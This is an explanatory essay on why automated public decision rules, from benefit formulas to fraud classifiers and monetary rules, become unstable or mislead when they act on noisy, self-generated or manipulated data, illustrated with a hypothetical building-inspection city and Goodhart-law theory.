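# Why automated public decisions become unstable when they optimise noisy or manipulated data

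## What does it mean for a government to steer by public data automatically?

Algorithmic governance is the use of a fixed procedure to turn public data into public decisions. The data may be official statistics, administrative records, sensor readings, surveys or comments from citizens. The procedure may be a formula in a statute, a statistical model that scores individual cases, or a language model that summarises text. Only some of these procedures use AI, and governments used formulas long before they trained models. Officials decide in advance how the data will affect decisions, so they do not have to debate each one separately.

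The yearly rise in American Social Security benefits is set by a formula, without any official choosing the number. The Social Security Act ties benefits to the Consumer Price Index for Urban Wage Earners and Clerical Workers (CPI-W), so a one percent rise in the index brings a one percent rise in benefits. The increase for 2027 is 3.6 percent and will reach 76 million people (Social Security Administration, *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027*, 2026).

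A trained score, by contrast, comes from a model fitted to past cases. The model gives each new case a number that affects what happens to the case next. In the UK, people who claim the benefit Universal Credit can ask for an advance before their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of fraud in these requests before the department pays. In a separate fairness assessment, DWP counted 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion.

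Government offices use language models too. DSIT's *Consult*, a record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a tool that identifies themes in the public's answers to consultations before analysts take over. A full rollout across government is planned for 2027, according to the tool's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026).

"Automatically" is therefore a matter of degree. The benefit formula leaves no one a decision to make unless the law changes. The advances model refers some claimants for a review, where they may have to find and supply more evidence, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Consult only affects what an official reads before deciding, though an official with thousands of answers and one summary may well rely on the summary.

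### The loop, and a city that follows its complaints

Each of these rules is part of a loop. The world produces a signal, the public data that the rule reads, and the rule turns that signal into an action. The action changes the world, a little or a lot, and the changed world produces the next signal.

Some rules barely affect the data they respond to. Raising pensions, for example, probably has only a small effect on next year's price index. Other rules affect their data strongly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model marks an applicant as a likely defaulter. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which strains the applicant, and the applicant defaults. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning prediction that alters what it predicts.

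A hypothetical city's goal is for its residents to live in safe buildings. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody knows how many boilers are about to fail. The city does know how many complaints come from each district, so it sends building inspectors where complaints are highest. The complaint count is a proxy, a signal that stands in for the goal.

The city has little choice but to use a proxy. In the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), the neuroscientist Oliver Braganza argues that every decision system, whether a person, an animal or a machine, has to rely on proxies because its information is incomplete.

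Next comes the question of how hard the city reacts. Say that a district ordinarily has 200 complaints and 30 inspectors a month. The gain, written k, is the number of extra inspectors the city sends for each extra complaint. With k = 0.1, thirty extra complaints bring three more inspectors. With k = 0.5 they bring fifteen. (The benefit formula, by the same reckoning, has a gain of exactly one.)

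Finally, suppose the city replaces its simple formula with a model that predicts which buildings are dangerous. Every January, the city retrains the model, meaning it re-estimates the model on the past year's complaints and inspection results. The new rule learns from data the city gathered while the old rule was in force.

Albania's labour inspectorate has a tool of this kind, called MIRA. eTrade for all, a trade and development partnership, reports that MIRA learns from more than 12,000 inspections a year, with over 100 variables for each, and presents this as steady improvement. Whether MIRA does improve depends a good deal on how the inspectorate chooses which workplaces to inspect.

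Most inspectorates do not yet steer by data automatically. The OECD notes that services that plan by risk generally still set their criteria through "common sense" discussions among inspectors. The UK's Food Standards Agency built a model to rank food businesses for hygiene inspection but decided not to put it into live use, according to its report *Developing an AI-based proof of concept that prioritises businesses*.

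### How the signal goes bad

Some of the error in the city's complaint count is noise, meaning error nobody intended. For example, a clerk may file a call under the wrong district, or a holiday may leave the phones unattended for a week, so that the backlog is counted in the following month.

Manipulation is a change that somebody makes to the signal in order to influence the decision. For example, a landlord might get friends to report false defects in a competitor's buildings. Manipulation can also use true reports, as when a tenants' association asks its members to report every genuine defect on the same day so that inspectors visit their district sooner.

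Some of the data are also self-generated, meaning that they exist only because of where the city acted before. The city has inspection results only for buildings that its inspectors visited, so a model trained on those results learns nothing directly about the rest. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same gap in lending, where a bank's later data cover only the loans it approved. One way to address this gap is to look at some cases that the model did not choose. DWP did this with its advances model and, according to the National Audit Office, found the model around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a randomised control sample.

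The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Averaging the count over six months reduces the effect of the clerk's mistakes, but does little about a landlord who keeps getting his friends to phone. Self-generated data can mislead even when every entry is correct, because the problem is which entries exist.

### What the loop can then do

The mildest problem is amplified fluctuation, in which random errors in the data cause swings in decisions, and a higher gain makes those swings larger. If a clerk accidentally records ten complaints in the wrong district, the city misplaces one inspector at a gain of 0.1 and five at a gain of 0.5, even though no building has changed.

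To see how oscillation can arise, suppose that each extra inspector removes the cause of five complaints by the following month, and that each inspector the city withdraws lets the cause of five more build up. A district is 30 complaints above its usual level.

- With k = 0.1, the city sends 3 inspectors, who remove 15 complaints. The excess falls to 15, then to 7.5, and fades.
- With k = 0.3, the city sends 9 inspectors, who remove 45. The district drops to 15 below its usual level, climbs to 7.5 above it, and settles after a few shrinking swings.
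- With k = 0.5, the city sends 15 inspectors, who remove 75. The district drops to 45 below, the city pulls out 22 or 23 inspectors, and the count rebounds to about 67 above. Each swing is half as large again as the one before.

Notice that the complaints in this example are perfectly accurate. The city simply reacts too hard to information that is a month old.

A runaway loop is a cycle in which each decision strengthens the data that led to it. Suppose now that visits lead to more calls instead of fewer, because inspectors leave a card with the hotline number. Each extra inspector brings in three extra complaints the next month, about defects that tenants would once have ignored. At a gain of 0.5, ten stray complaints bring five inspectors, who bring fifteen complaints, which bring seven or eight inspectors, and the numbers keep growing. At a gain of 0.1, the same ten complaints bring one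 inspector, who brings three complaints, too few to bring another inspector. Predictive policing, which directs patrols by past crime records, can form the same kind of loop.

Whether a loop tends to swing back and forth or run away depends largely on whether its action weakens or strengthens the signal that prompted it. Fybish and Susnjak call these self-negating and self-fulfilling loops, with examples from hospitals. A forecast that a patient will be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A forecast that a patient will die can bring about the death by leading doctors to withdraw treatment.

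The remaining outcome looks like success. Tenants who know their rights and do not fear eviction call the city often. The city fixes their dripping taps, and complaints fall year after year. Meanwhile, boilers corrode in buildings where nobody dares to call. This is proxy failure, in which the proxy (here, the number of complaints) keeps improving while the goal (safer buildings) stops improving or gets worse.

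Engineers call a system unstable when a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. Proxy failure is not instability in this strict sense, because the city returns to the same wrong allocation after every bad month. (Amplified fluctuation is a borderline case, since the swings are harmful but need not grow.) If anything, proxy failure is harder to catch than a swing, because nothing on the chart looks alarming.

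Even a steady rule can be criticised for what it tracks. The Social Security benefit formula is meant to protect purchasing power, but it uses the CPI-W, which is based on workers' spending. In CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* (2026), advocates for older people object that their members spend more on healthcare, whose cost has tended to rise faster than overall inflation, and ask for an index based on older people's spending.

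### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two sayings from the 1970s stand behind most writing on this subject. Neither came from work on AI.

The British economist Charles Goodhart studied monetary policy when central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), published on a central-banking blog, Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and other upheavals would have done some damage anyway. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had picked as targets.

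At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a restatement that he credits to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. The original is narrower because it concerns what happens to a statistical relationship when it is used for control.

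Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea at about the same time while studying social programmes. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) grew out of a conference in Hungary in May 1974. In the reprint, Campbell (2011) offers two "pessimistic laws", which later writers have combined. The first concerns damage to the signal: the more a quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making, "the more subject it will be ...". The second is that this use also damages the world being measured, because it makes the indicator more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

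Campbell's best example is from Chicago. Voting there had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to tamper with them. Until recently, hardly any political decision had depended on the census.

The evidence for these laws is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Goodhart describes his as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and Campbell calls his own evidence predominantly anecdotal. Braganza, who reviewed cases from economics, education, biology and AI with three colleagues, argues more cautiously that using a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal, but that this pressure does not always prevail. A firm goes out of business if its internal indicators lead it to make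 useless products, and its managers know this, but a building inspectorate seldom faces that kind of correction.

### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

Goodhart's sentence does not explain why the regularity collapses. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In their basic model, a regulator cannot see the goal G, so it sets a threshold c and selects the cases whose proxy M is at least c. The city, for example, inspects every district whose complaint count reaches the threshold.

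The regressional variant comes from noise alone. The proxy equals the goal plus random error, M = G + error, so picking the districts with the highest counts also tends to pick those where chance pushed the count up. Suppose that half of the variance in complaints between districts reflects real danger and half is chance, both following a bell curve. The best estimate for a district 60 complaints above average is then only 30 complaints' worth of extra danger. The city still does better than if it chose districts at random, but the districts it picks will tend to be less dangerous than their counts suggest. Every imperfect measure has this problem. It may also partly explain what happened with Goodhart's monetary targets, because a government that picks whichever measure has looked steadiest so far will tend to pick one whose steadiness was partly luck.

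In the extremal variant, selecting for high values leads the city to act on cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that in ordinary months every ten complaints point to one dangerous building. Then the lift fails in a single tower block and 300 residents phone about it. By the usual ratio, 300 complaints imply thirty dangerous buildings, but there is only one broken lift. This ratio was sound for the range of counts used to estimate it, but the city acts on the highest counts, which lie outside that range.

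In the causal variant, the problem starts with the city's own intervention. The hotline cards, for example, lead tenants in the visited buildings to call about smaller defects, so a count of 200 now indicates less danger than it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the regulator understood the original situation correctly. They give the example of a developer who measures the wind correctly and then builds so many windmills that the wind changes.

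In the adversarial variant, people distort the data to serve their own aims. A landlord with a dangerous building warns his tenants that complaints lead to rent rises. They stop calling, the count drops below the threshold, and the inspectors go elsewhere. This differs from random error because the landlord can find out what the threshold is and adjust to it. The city can also create the problem itself through rewards, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. If the city paid its inspectors a bonus for each complaint they resolved, some of them would soon get friends to report trivial faults, such as loose door handles.

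## Can honest measurement error make a rule destabilise what it steers?

When the city's complaint counts swung back and forth, every complaint was accurate. Honest mistakes in the count need only one more term. The smallest model of such a loop is a single line:

next gap = gap − k × (gap + error) + shock

The gap is the difference between a district's complaints and their usual level. The city sees the gap plus some error, and acts to remove k times what it sees. The shock stands for everything else that happens during the month. The gain k now measures the city's response in complaints removed instead of inspectors sent. Each inspector removed five complaints, so the earlier gains of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

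### Noise, gain and delay

Suppose that errors and shocks average zero, that neither depends on what came before, and that the shocks have a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a variance of 4 means typical deviations twice as large as a variance of 1.) A fraction 1 − k of each gap survives into the next month. In the long run the variance of the gap, V, stops changing, so it has to satisfy

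V = (1 − k)² × V + k² × error variance + 1

and therefore

V = (k² × error variance + 1) / (2k − k²).

| Gain k | Variance of the gap, accurate data | Variance of the gap, error variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| 0.39 | 1.59 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 13.33 |

If its data are accurate, the city should remove the whole gap every month. The same rule produces five times the variance when the data are noisy, because much of the city's effort goes into reacting to clerical errors. The best gain (k, the fraction of the measured gap removed each month) then falls from 1 to about 0.39. Correcting too little can be even worse than correcting the whole measured gap, as happens at k = 0.1.

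At a gain of 0.39, the true gap has a variance of 2.56 and the error has a variance of 4, so about 39 percent of the variation in the readings is real. The best guess at the true gap is therefore 39 percent of the reading, which is the amount the city should remove. The same discount applied when the city used a noisy proxy to pick its worst districts.

In this loop, a noisy rule is never worse than no rule, because a gap never closes unless somebody acts. It can be worse when gaps partly close by themselves, as many do. Suppose that landlords repair some defects unprompted, so a fifth of any gap disappears each month. If the city does nothing, the variance of the gap is 2.78. If it has accurate data and cancels the remaining four-fifths, the variance is 1. If it follows the same rule on data with an error variance of 4, the variance is 3.56, so the residents would be better off without the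 rule. With the same noisy data, a gentler gain of about 0.25 brings the variance down to 1.79. In general, the full-strength rule does harm once the variance of the error exceeds the variance that the gap would have if left alone.

Honest measurement error can make a rule harmful, but it can't make this loop unstable. Each error adds a disturbance that is multiplied by 1 − k at each step, just as a real shock would be. Noise therefore makes the swings larger, but the gain, k, determines whether each disturbance dies out, which it does for any k between 0 and 2. The city's gain of 2.5 was above that range.

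Delay lowers the limit on k. If the city acts on last month's count, the swings die out only when k is below 1. With counts two months old, k has to be below about 0.62. If k is 0.8 and a district is suddenly 100 complaints above normal, acting on current data cuts the excess to 20, then to 4. With data two months old, the city does nothing about the excess for two months, then keeps cutting after the problem has gone. Complaints then fall to 156 below normal and later rebound to 215 above.

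Averaging several readings reduces noise, but it also lowers the highest safe gain because the average includes old readings. If the city acts on the average of its last three counts, it cuts the variance of independent errors to a third, and the highest safe gain falls from 2 to 1.5.

If the count is always 20 too high, the district settles 20 below its proper level, where the reading is zero and the city sees nothing to correct. The gain does not change where the district settles, so caution, which helps against temporary errors, does not help against a constant one in this loop.

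### A test on American monetary policy

Economists have tested these ideas on interest rates, with no AI involved. When Athanasios Orphanides worked at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, many studies recommended that it respond more strongly to inflation and output. Those studies assumed that the bank knew the current level of both accurately. In *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information*, Orphanides (1998) examined what would happen if the bank had to use the figures available when it set rates.

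His model has two equations, with half a year as the period:

inflation = previous inflation + 0.18 × output gap + shock

output gap = 0.76 × previous output gap − 0.29 × (previous real interest rate − its normal level) + shock

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain, and the real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Orphanides estimated the numbers from American data for 1980 to 1992. In the output equation, about a quarter of any gap closes by itself in half a year and policy can remove the rest, much as in the city where landlords make some repairs on their own.

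The central bank follows a rule of the form

real interest rate = normal level + γ × (inflation − target) + δ × output gap

where γ and δ are two gains. The rule takes its shape from one that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, with both gains at one half.

Orphanides measured the noise by comparing figures in the Greenbook, the briefing that Federal Reserve staff prepared before each policy meeting, with the figures for the same periods as they stood at the end of 1994. He treated the later figures as the truth. The errors in inflation had a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points and showed no pattern over time. The errors in the output gap were larger and lasted longer. On average, the staff estimated that the economy was 3.99 percent below its potential, compared with 1.64 percent in the later data. About 91 percent of each error carried over into the next half-year, so an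 error took nearly four years to halve.

Orphanides then put the errors into the rule. Write a for the error in measured inflation and b for the error in the measured output gap, each positive when the reading is too high. The real interest rate that the bank actually produces is

normal level + γ × (inflation − target) + δ × output gap + (1 + γ) × a + δ × b.

The last two terms are pure noise, and the gains multiply both, so a bank cannot respond more strongly to the economy without also responding more strongly to measurement errors. The multiplier on inflation error is 1 + γ, rather than γ, because the bank also misjudges its own interest rate after inflation.

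The "naive" rule is the one that works best on accurate data. The "efficient" rule is the best that the bank can do if it knows how bad its data are and still responds only to the latest readings. These are the gains Orphanides calculated for a bank that cares equally about stable inflation and stable output, with Taylor's own values for comparison:

| Rule | Response to inflation (γ) | Response to output gap (δ) |
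|---|---|---|
| Naive, no error in the data | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Efficient, error as in 1980–1992 | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| Efficient, error twice as large | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Taylor's 1993 values | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The response to the output gap falls by more than half, and almost to zero if the errors double. It falls because, with a naive gain of 2.61, the average output-gap error of 2.35 points would by itself put the real interest rate about six points too low.

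In simulations without noise, the naive rules kept inflation and output far steadier than they had been in the American economy between 1980 and 1992, when the standard deviation was 2.27 points for inflation and 2.44 for the output gap. Once Orphanides added the errors, the same rules did worse than that actual record. The efficient rules did about as well as the record, which suggests that the Federal Reserve's apparently timid policy did nearly as well as any simple rule could have.

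That flattering conclusion is less certain than the mechanism. Orphanides assumes that the bank knows the structure of the economy exactly, and leaves out how policy affects what people expect. He also warns that the historical record is not strictly comparable, because inflation fell a long way over those years. The comparison between naive and efficient rules depends less on that record, because he ran both in the same simulated economy.

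### Did bad data cause the inflation of the 1970s?

Orphanides later made a bolder claim about the 1970s, when American inflation rose sharply. Economists commonly treat that inflation as one of the Federal Reserve's worst failures. Using revised data, Taylor had argued in 1999 that interest rates were consistently lower than his rule prescribed, so following it would have helped the bank avoid the inflation.

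Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the exercise with figures that the government had published at the time. The rule then gave very different interest rates, close to those the Federal Reserve actually set in the 1970s.

Most of the difference came from the output gap. The government assumed that the economy could grow by about 4 percent a year and that 4 percent unemployment was normal, and it was slow to give up either belief. The official estimate of the gap was about two points too pessimistic in 1969 and more than ten points too pessimistic by 1975. With Taylor's gain of one half, those errors would make interest rates about one point too low in 1969 and more than five points too low by 1975.

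Under Taylor's rule a lasting error of this kind has a predictable result. The two gains are equal, so the rule comes to rest when inflation is above its target by exactly as much as the bank believes output is below potential. If the bank wrongly sees a shortfall of 6 percent, and its inflation target is 2 percent, inflation settles at 8. Nothing swings here. The rule holds the economy steadily in the wrong place, as the constant miscount did to the city. (A smaller gain on output alone does help, because it is the ratio of the two gains that counts. Halving it would bring inflation down to 5 percent.)

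Taylor and Orphanides disagree about whether a fair test of the rule uses revised data or the data available at the time. Revised data show how well the rule would work if policymakers knew the state of the economy. A government thinking of adopting a rule would have to act without the revisions, so the data available at the time seem to make the better test.

It is harder to show that officials believed the figures. Orphanides has good evidence for August 1970, when the Federal Reserve's policy committee was evenly split and a governor argued for lower rates by citing a projected output gap of 5.5 to 6 percent. But in 1975 the committee declined to ease policy further, though its staff saw little inflation risk in doing so. During 1976 it kept interest rates about two percentage points above the level the rule prescribed, as if it had already guessed that the next revision would shrink the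 gap. Orphanides himself says that the committee did not literally follow Taylor's rule. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the rule would probably not have prevented the inflation, because it relied on the same inaccurate estimates of the output gap.

The Federal Reserve staff's estimates of the output gap have since become steadier. *Which Output Gap Estimates Are Stable in Real Time and Why?* (Barbarino, Berge and colleagues, 2020) compares the standard deviation of later revisions to these estimates with that of the gap itself. The ratio was 1.51 for 1975 to 1997, so the revisions varied more than the gap, and 0.43 for 1998 to 2013. This weakens the case for applying Orphanides's exact gains today, although an estimate can be wrong even if it is never revised.

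Another response is to stop using the doubtful number. Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, propose that the bank start from its last interest rate and adjust it for inflation and for the change in unemployment. A bank that follows this rule never needs to know what level of unemployment is normal. If it has misjudged that level by two points for ten years, the mistake drops out of the calculation. (Central banks can also steer by private forecasts, but those forecasts respond to the bank in turn.)

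In their simulations, a bank that underestimates the error in its estimates does considerably worse than one that overestimates it. They therefore advise policymakers to act as if their uncertainty were greater than it appears. This advice is useful to anyone setting a gain, because the size of the error is usually uncertain too.

However, a rule based on changes is more sensitive to random error. When two readings have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their difference has twice that variance. Such a rule therefore works badly when a survey is too small, although it copes well with a mistaken belief that lasts for years.

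### How noisy are official figures now?

Surveys in both the United States and Britain have been losing respondents. (The errors below are honest ones; governments that falsify their figures present a different problem.)

The American unemployment rate comes from a monthly survey of households, and the count of jobs comes from a separate survey of employers. Between October 2015 and September 2025, the response rate fell from 87 to 69 percent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 percent for the employer survey, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The household survey's response rate was 64 percent in November 2025, which Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* describes as the lowest in recent history.

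The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the unemployment rate, says in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that a net change of fewer than 50 responses could now move the national rate by 0.1 percentage points. Twenty years ago, one month of data was enough to establish that a change of 0.18 points was statistically significant, but now it takes two months. Users who want the old level of confidence therefore have to accept more delay in exchange for less noise.

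BLS has also lowered the survey's precision standard. A monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate used to be enough to count as significant, but GAO reports that the requirement has been 0.3 points since April 2025.

The job count has a different weakness because BLS publishes the first figure before many employers have replied. It initially reported that the economy had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally, in February 2025, 148,000. A rule that acted on each release would have adjusted policy four times because of revisions to a single month's figure.

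BLS also checks the survey once a year against unemployment-insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of jobs. These checks lowered the employment total by 0.4 percent for March 2024, the largest such revision since 2009, and by 0.5 percent for March 2025.

Twelve of the 14 specialists GAO interviewed still considered the accuracy acceptable for economic decisions. A low response rate does not necessarily bias the result, since BLS notes that the two are not closely related. The studies GAO reviewed found little bias in the unemployment rate, though none of them covers the years since 2021.

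In the version of Taylor's rule that uses unemployment, an error of 0.1 points in the unemployment rate moves the interest rate by 0.1 points, whereas the misjudged output gap of 1975 moved it by more than five. National sampling error therefore matters little for monetary policy, as long as the response is moderate. It matters more for small areas, because the government also uses state and local labour figures to allocate federal funds, and BLS says that these figures have become less reliable too.

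Britain had worse problems with its figures. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces the unemployment rate from its Labour Force Survey, which interviews each household five times at three-month intervals. The response rate was 17.4 percent at its lowest point in 2023, according to Civil Service World's *ONS efforts to transform Labour Force Survey hit staff wellbeing*. The ONS suspended publications based on the survey from October 2023 to February 2024, and from 2024 they were no longer accredited official statistics (ONS 2026).

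The survey has since recovered a good deal. The usable sample, including households whose missing answers ONS fills in, rose from about 44,000 people in the summer of 2023 to about 80,000 in early 2026. Part of the increase comes from approaching more households, because most still do not take part. ONS reports a response rate in Great Britain of 25.1 percent for January to March 2026, excluding the filled-in cases. The margin of error for the employment rate is back in its pre-pandemic range, but the margin for unemployment is still wider than it was.

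Improvements to the survey can also take 15 months to show fully in the estimates, because households stay in it for a year. Mistakes can add delay too. In May 2026 ONS assigned too few telephone interviewers and filled many of the resulting gaps with answers households had given three months earlier. Its simulations suggest that this rarely moved the headline rates by more than 0.1 points, but some of the "current" data were three months old, and that kind of delay lowers a loop's safe gain.

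ONS warns particularly against comparing one month with the next. The survey interviews entirely different households in consecutive months, so most of an apparent change may be chance. ONS recommends using three-month estimates instead. Orphanides and Williams suggest a rule that responds to changes in unemployment, but such a rule would have to use those slower figures or accept a great deal of noise.

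ONS has been building a replacement that people can answer online. After an assessment in July 2026, two ONS directors reported in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* that it was not ready (McKeown and Lambert, 2026). They expect to switch in November 2027 if the evidence supports it, and say that running both surveys until then affects the quality of each. ONS does not plan to seek renewed accreditation for figures from the old survey before the switch.

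## When does stronger optimisation of a flawed measure make the real outcome worse?

A central bank's rule moves one number up or down, and it does harm by moving that number too far. Many other public rules rank buildings, benefit claims or bids by a score and act on the highest. Optimising harder with these rules means being more selective, by searching more records for each one picked, so there is no gain (strength of response) to lower.

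We assume for now that nobody, including landlords and tenants, reacts to the ranking, and that every error in the scores is accidental.

### A poor score that keeps helping

Suppose that the city gives each building a danger score,

score = true danger + error,

and inspects the building with the highest score among the N it looks at. True danger follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error follows the same curve. This is a poor score, whose correlation with true danger is only 0.71.

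As with the noisy complaint counts, a high-scoring building's expected danger is only half its score. If the highest score among 100 buildings is 3.5, that building's expected danger is about 1.8. As the city searches more records, the top score rises and the gap between score and danger widens. But the expected danger of the chosen building also rises, so each extra record still improves the outcome on average.

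An overestimate therefore does not always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler case, in which every score is wrong by the same amount. This does not change the ranking, although a constant error did make the city's complaint loop settle at the wrong point.

### One corrupt record in a thousand

In the next case, the scores are exact, except that an old database puts a 10 in one of every 1,000 records, whatever the condition of the building. These scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true danger, so by the usual test they are much better than the previous ones.

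If none of the N records is corrupt, the city finds the most dangerous building. If at least one is corrupt, the city picks a 10, and the building behind it is an average one with an expected danger of 0. So

expected danger of the pick = 0.999^N × expected highest danger among N buildings.

| Records searched | Bell-curve error: winning score | Bell-curve error: true danger | Corrupt records: winning score | Corrupt records: true danger |
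|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

When some records are corrupt, the city does best by searching about 130 records. Beyond that, the growing chance of finding a false 10 outweighs the benefit of searching more. At 10,000 records, the city does about as well as it would by choosing a building at random, even though its winning scores are at their highest.

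An inspectorate usually selects a group of buildings. If a fraction e of all records is falsely ranked at the top and the city selects a fraction a, the false records take up e/a of the places, or all of them if a is no larger than e. In a city with 10,000 buildings and ten corrupt records at the top, the false records fill every place if the city selects ten buildings or fewer.

| Buildings inspected | Corrupt share of those inspected | Average true danger |
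|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.43 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.68 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

The same ten errors do little damage in the first row but severe damage in the last. The arithmetic is the same whether a database fault or a forger caused them. The city can halve the corrupt share by removing half the false records or by inspecting twice as many buildings.

### Why the tail of the error matters

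The two examples differ in how likely very large errors are. For a building that scores 6 with bell-curve error, a danger of 3 plus an error of 3 is about 8,100 times more likely than a danger of 0 plus an error of 6, because two moderate deviations are far more likely than one very large one.

If the error instead follows a power law, an error twice as large is always about eleven times less common. A danger of 0 plus an error of 6 is then eight times as likely as a danger of 3 plus an error of 3. This kind of error is called heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a bell curve.

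In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version. They select every case whose score exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is both heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the selected cases end up no better, on average, than all cases together. If the error is still independent but its tail is thin enough, as a bell curve's is, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal of the selected cases grows without limit.

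If the error is independent of how dangerous a building is, selecting buildings by score is on average no worse than choosing them at random, because a more dangerous building is always at least as likely to score above the threshold as a safer one. At worst, raising the threshold loses the improvement that a lower threshold had achieved.

Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded score as one safeguard, but the bound has to be low enough. Scores in the corrupt database never exceed 10, yet the expected danger of the record picked is almost nothing. If the city counts every score above 3 as 3 and breaks ties at random, 13 or 14 genuine records out of 10,000 tie with the ten corrupt ones, and the expected danger rises to about 1.9.

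In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) ask instead whether a higher score still goes with a higher goal value *among the selected cases*. They begin with goal values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the error is exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops improving the real outcome but does not make it worse. With an average error of 0.1, for instance, the expected goal reaches 0.90 when the rule selects the top tenth and stays there as the rule becomes stricter. An exponential error that passes a threshold exceeds it by the same amount on average, however high the threshold is, so a higher score above the threshold gives no further information about the goal.

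If the error follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal becomes negative among the selected cases, so the worst of them tend to have the highest scores. This happens because errors that exceed a high threshold do so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. If the score threshold is 4 and the average excess is two-thirds of the error needed to reach it, a case with a goal of 1 needs an error of 3 and scores 6 on average when it passes. A case with a goal of 0 needs an error of 4 and scores about 6.7.

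A heavy tail in the error does not cause this damage if the goal has a heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in this case, when both follow power laws, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top cases approaches 1. If a few buildings are hundreds of times more dangerous than the rest, the highest scores probably reflect real danger.

### Benign, weak and strong failure

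*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what finally happens to the goal. In the benign regime, the score stops distinguishing among the selected cases, but the goal still rises to its maximum, as in the bell-curve example. In the weak regime, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, as with the corrupt database. In the strong regime, the goal falls to its minimum.

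(The word "strong" has changed its meaning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it wherever score and goal become negatively correlated among the selected cases. Their example with a bounded goal and power-law error is strong in that older sense but weak in the newer one, because the goal falls back only to its average.)

The strong regime requires an error that depends on the goal. Suppose the false 10s appear only in the records of new buildings, whose average danger is −1. If the city searches 10,000 records, it will almost certainly pick a new building, with an expected danger of −1, and would do better to draw at random.

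Dependence is not always harmful, though. When goal and error jointly follow bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the regime stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. The part of a very high score that is real is then

(goal variance + covariance) / (goal variance + error variance + 2 × covariance),

where the covariance is positive if error and goal tend to rise together. With a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the real part is 67 percent when the two are unrelated. It is 62 percent when the covariance is 0.3 and 78 percent when it is −0.3.

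The condition on the variances matters. If the error variance is raised to 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less of the goal. But such a score is negatively related to the goal across all cases, not only at the top, so anyone who checked a random sample of reasonable size would probably notice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give no general theorem for heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal, but they prove a result for one family of cases. In this family, large errors come mostly with small values of the goal, and selection drives the goal down to zero. Oddly, the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, because only a very bad case can then produce an error of a given large size. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to about a sixteenth when it is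 5.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail grows heavier as the goal gets worse. They prove that the expected goal of the selected cases then falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. An auditor who checked only the average error and its spread would find nothing wrong with this measure. The proof shows that such measures can exist, but not how common they are.

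When the error is log-normal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), El-Mhamdi and Hoang find numerically that the goal may rise, fall and rise again as optimisation gets stronger. They have no proof of this and warn that the calculation may be unreliable.

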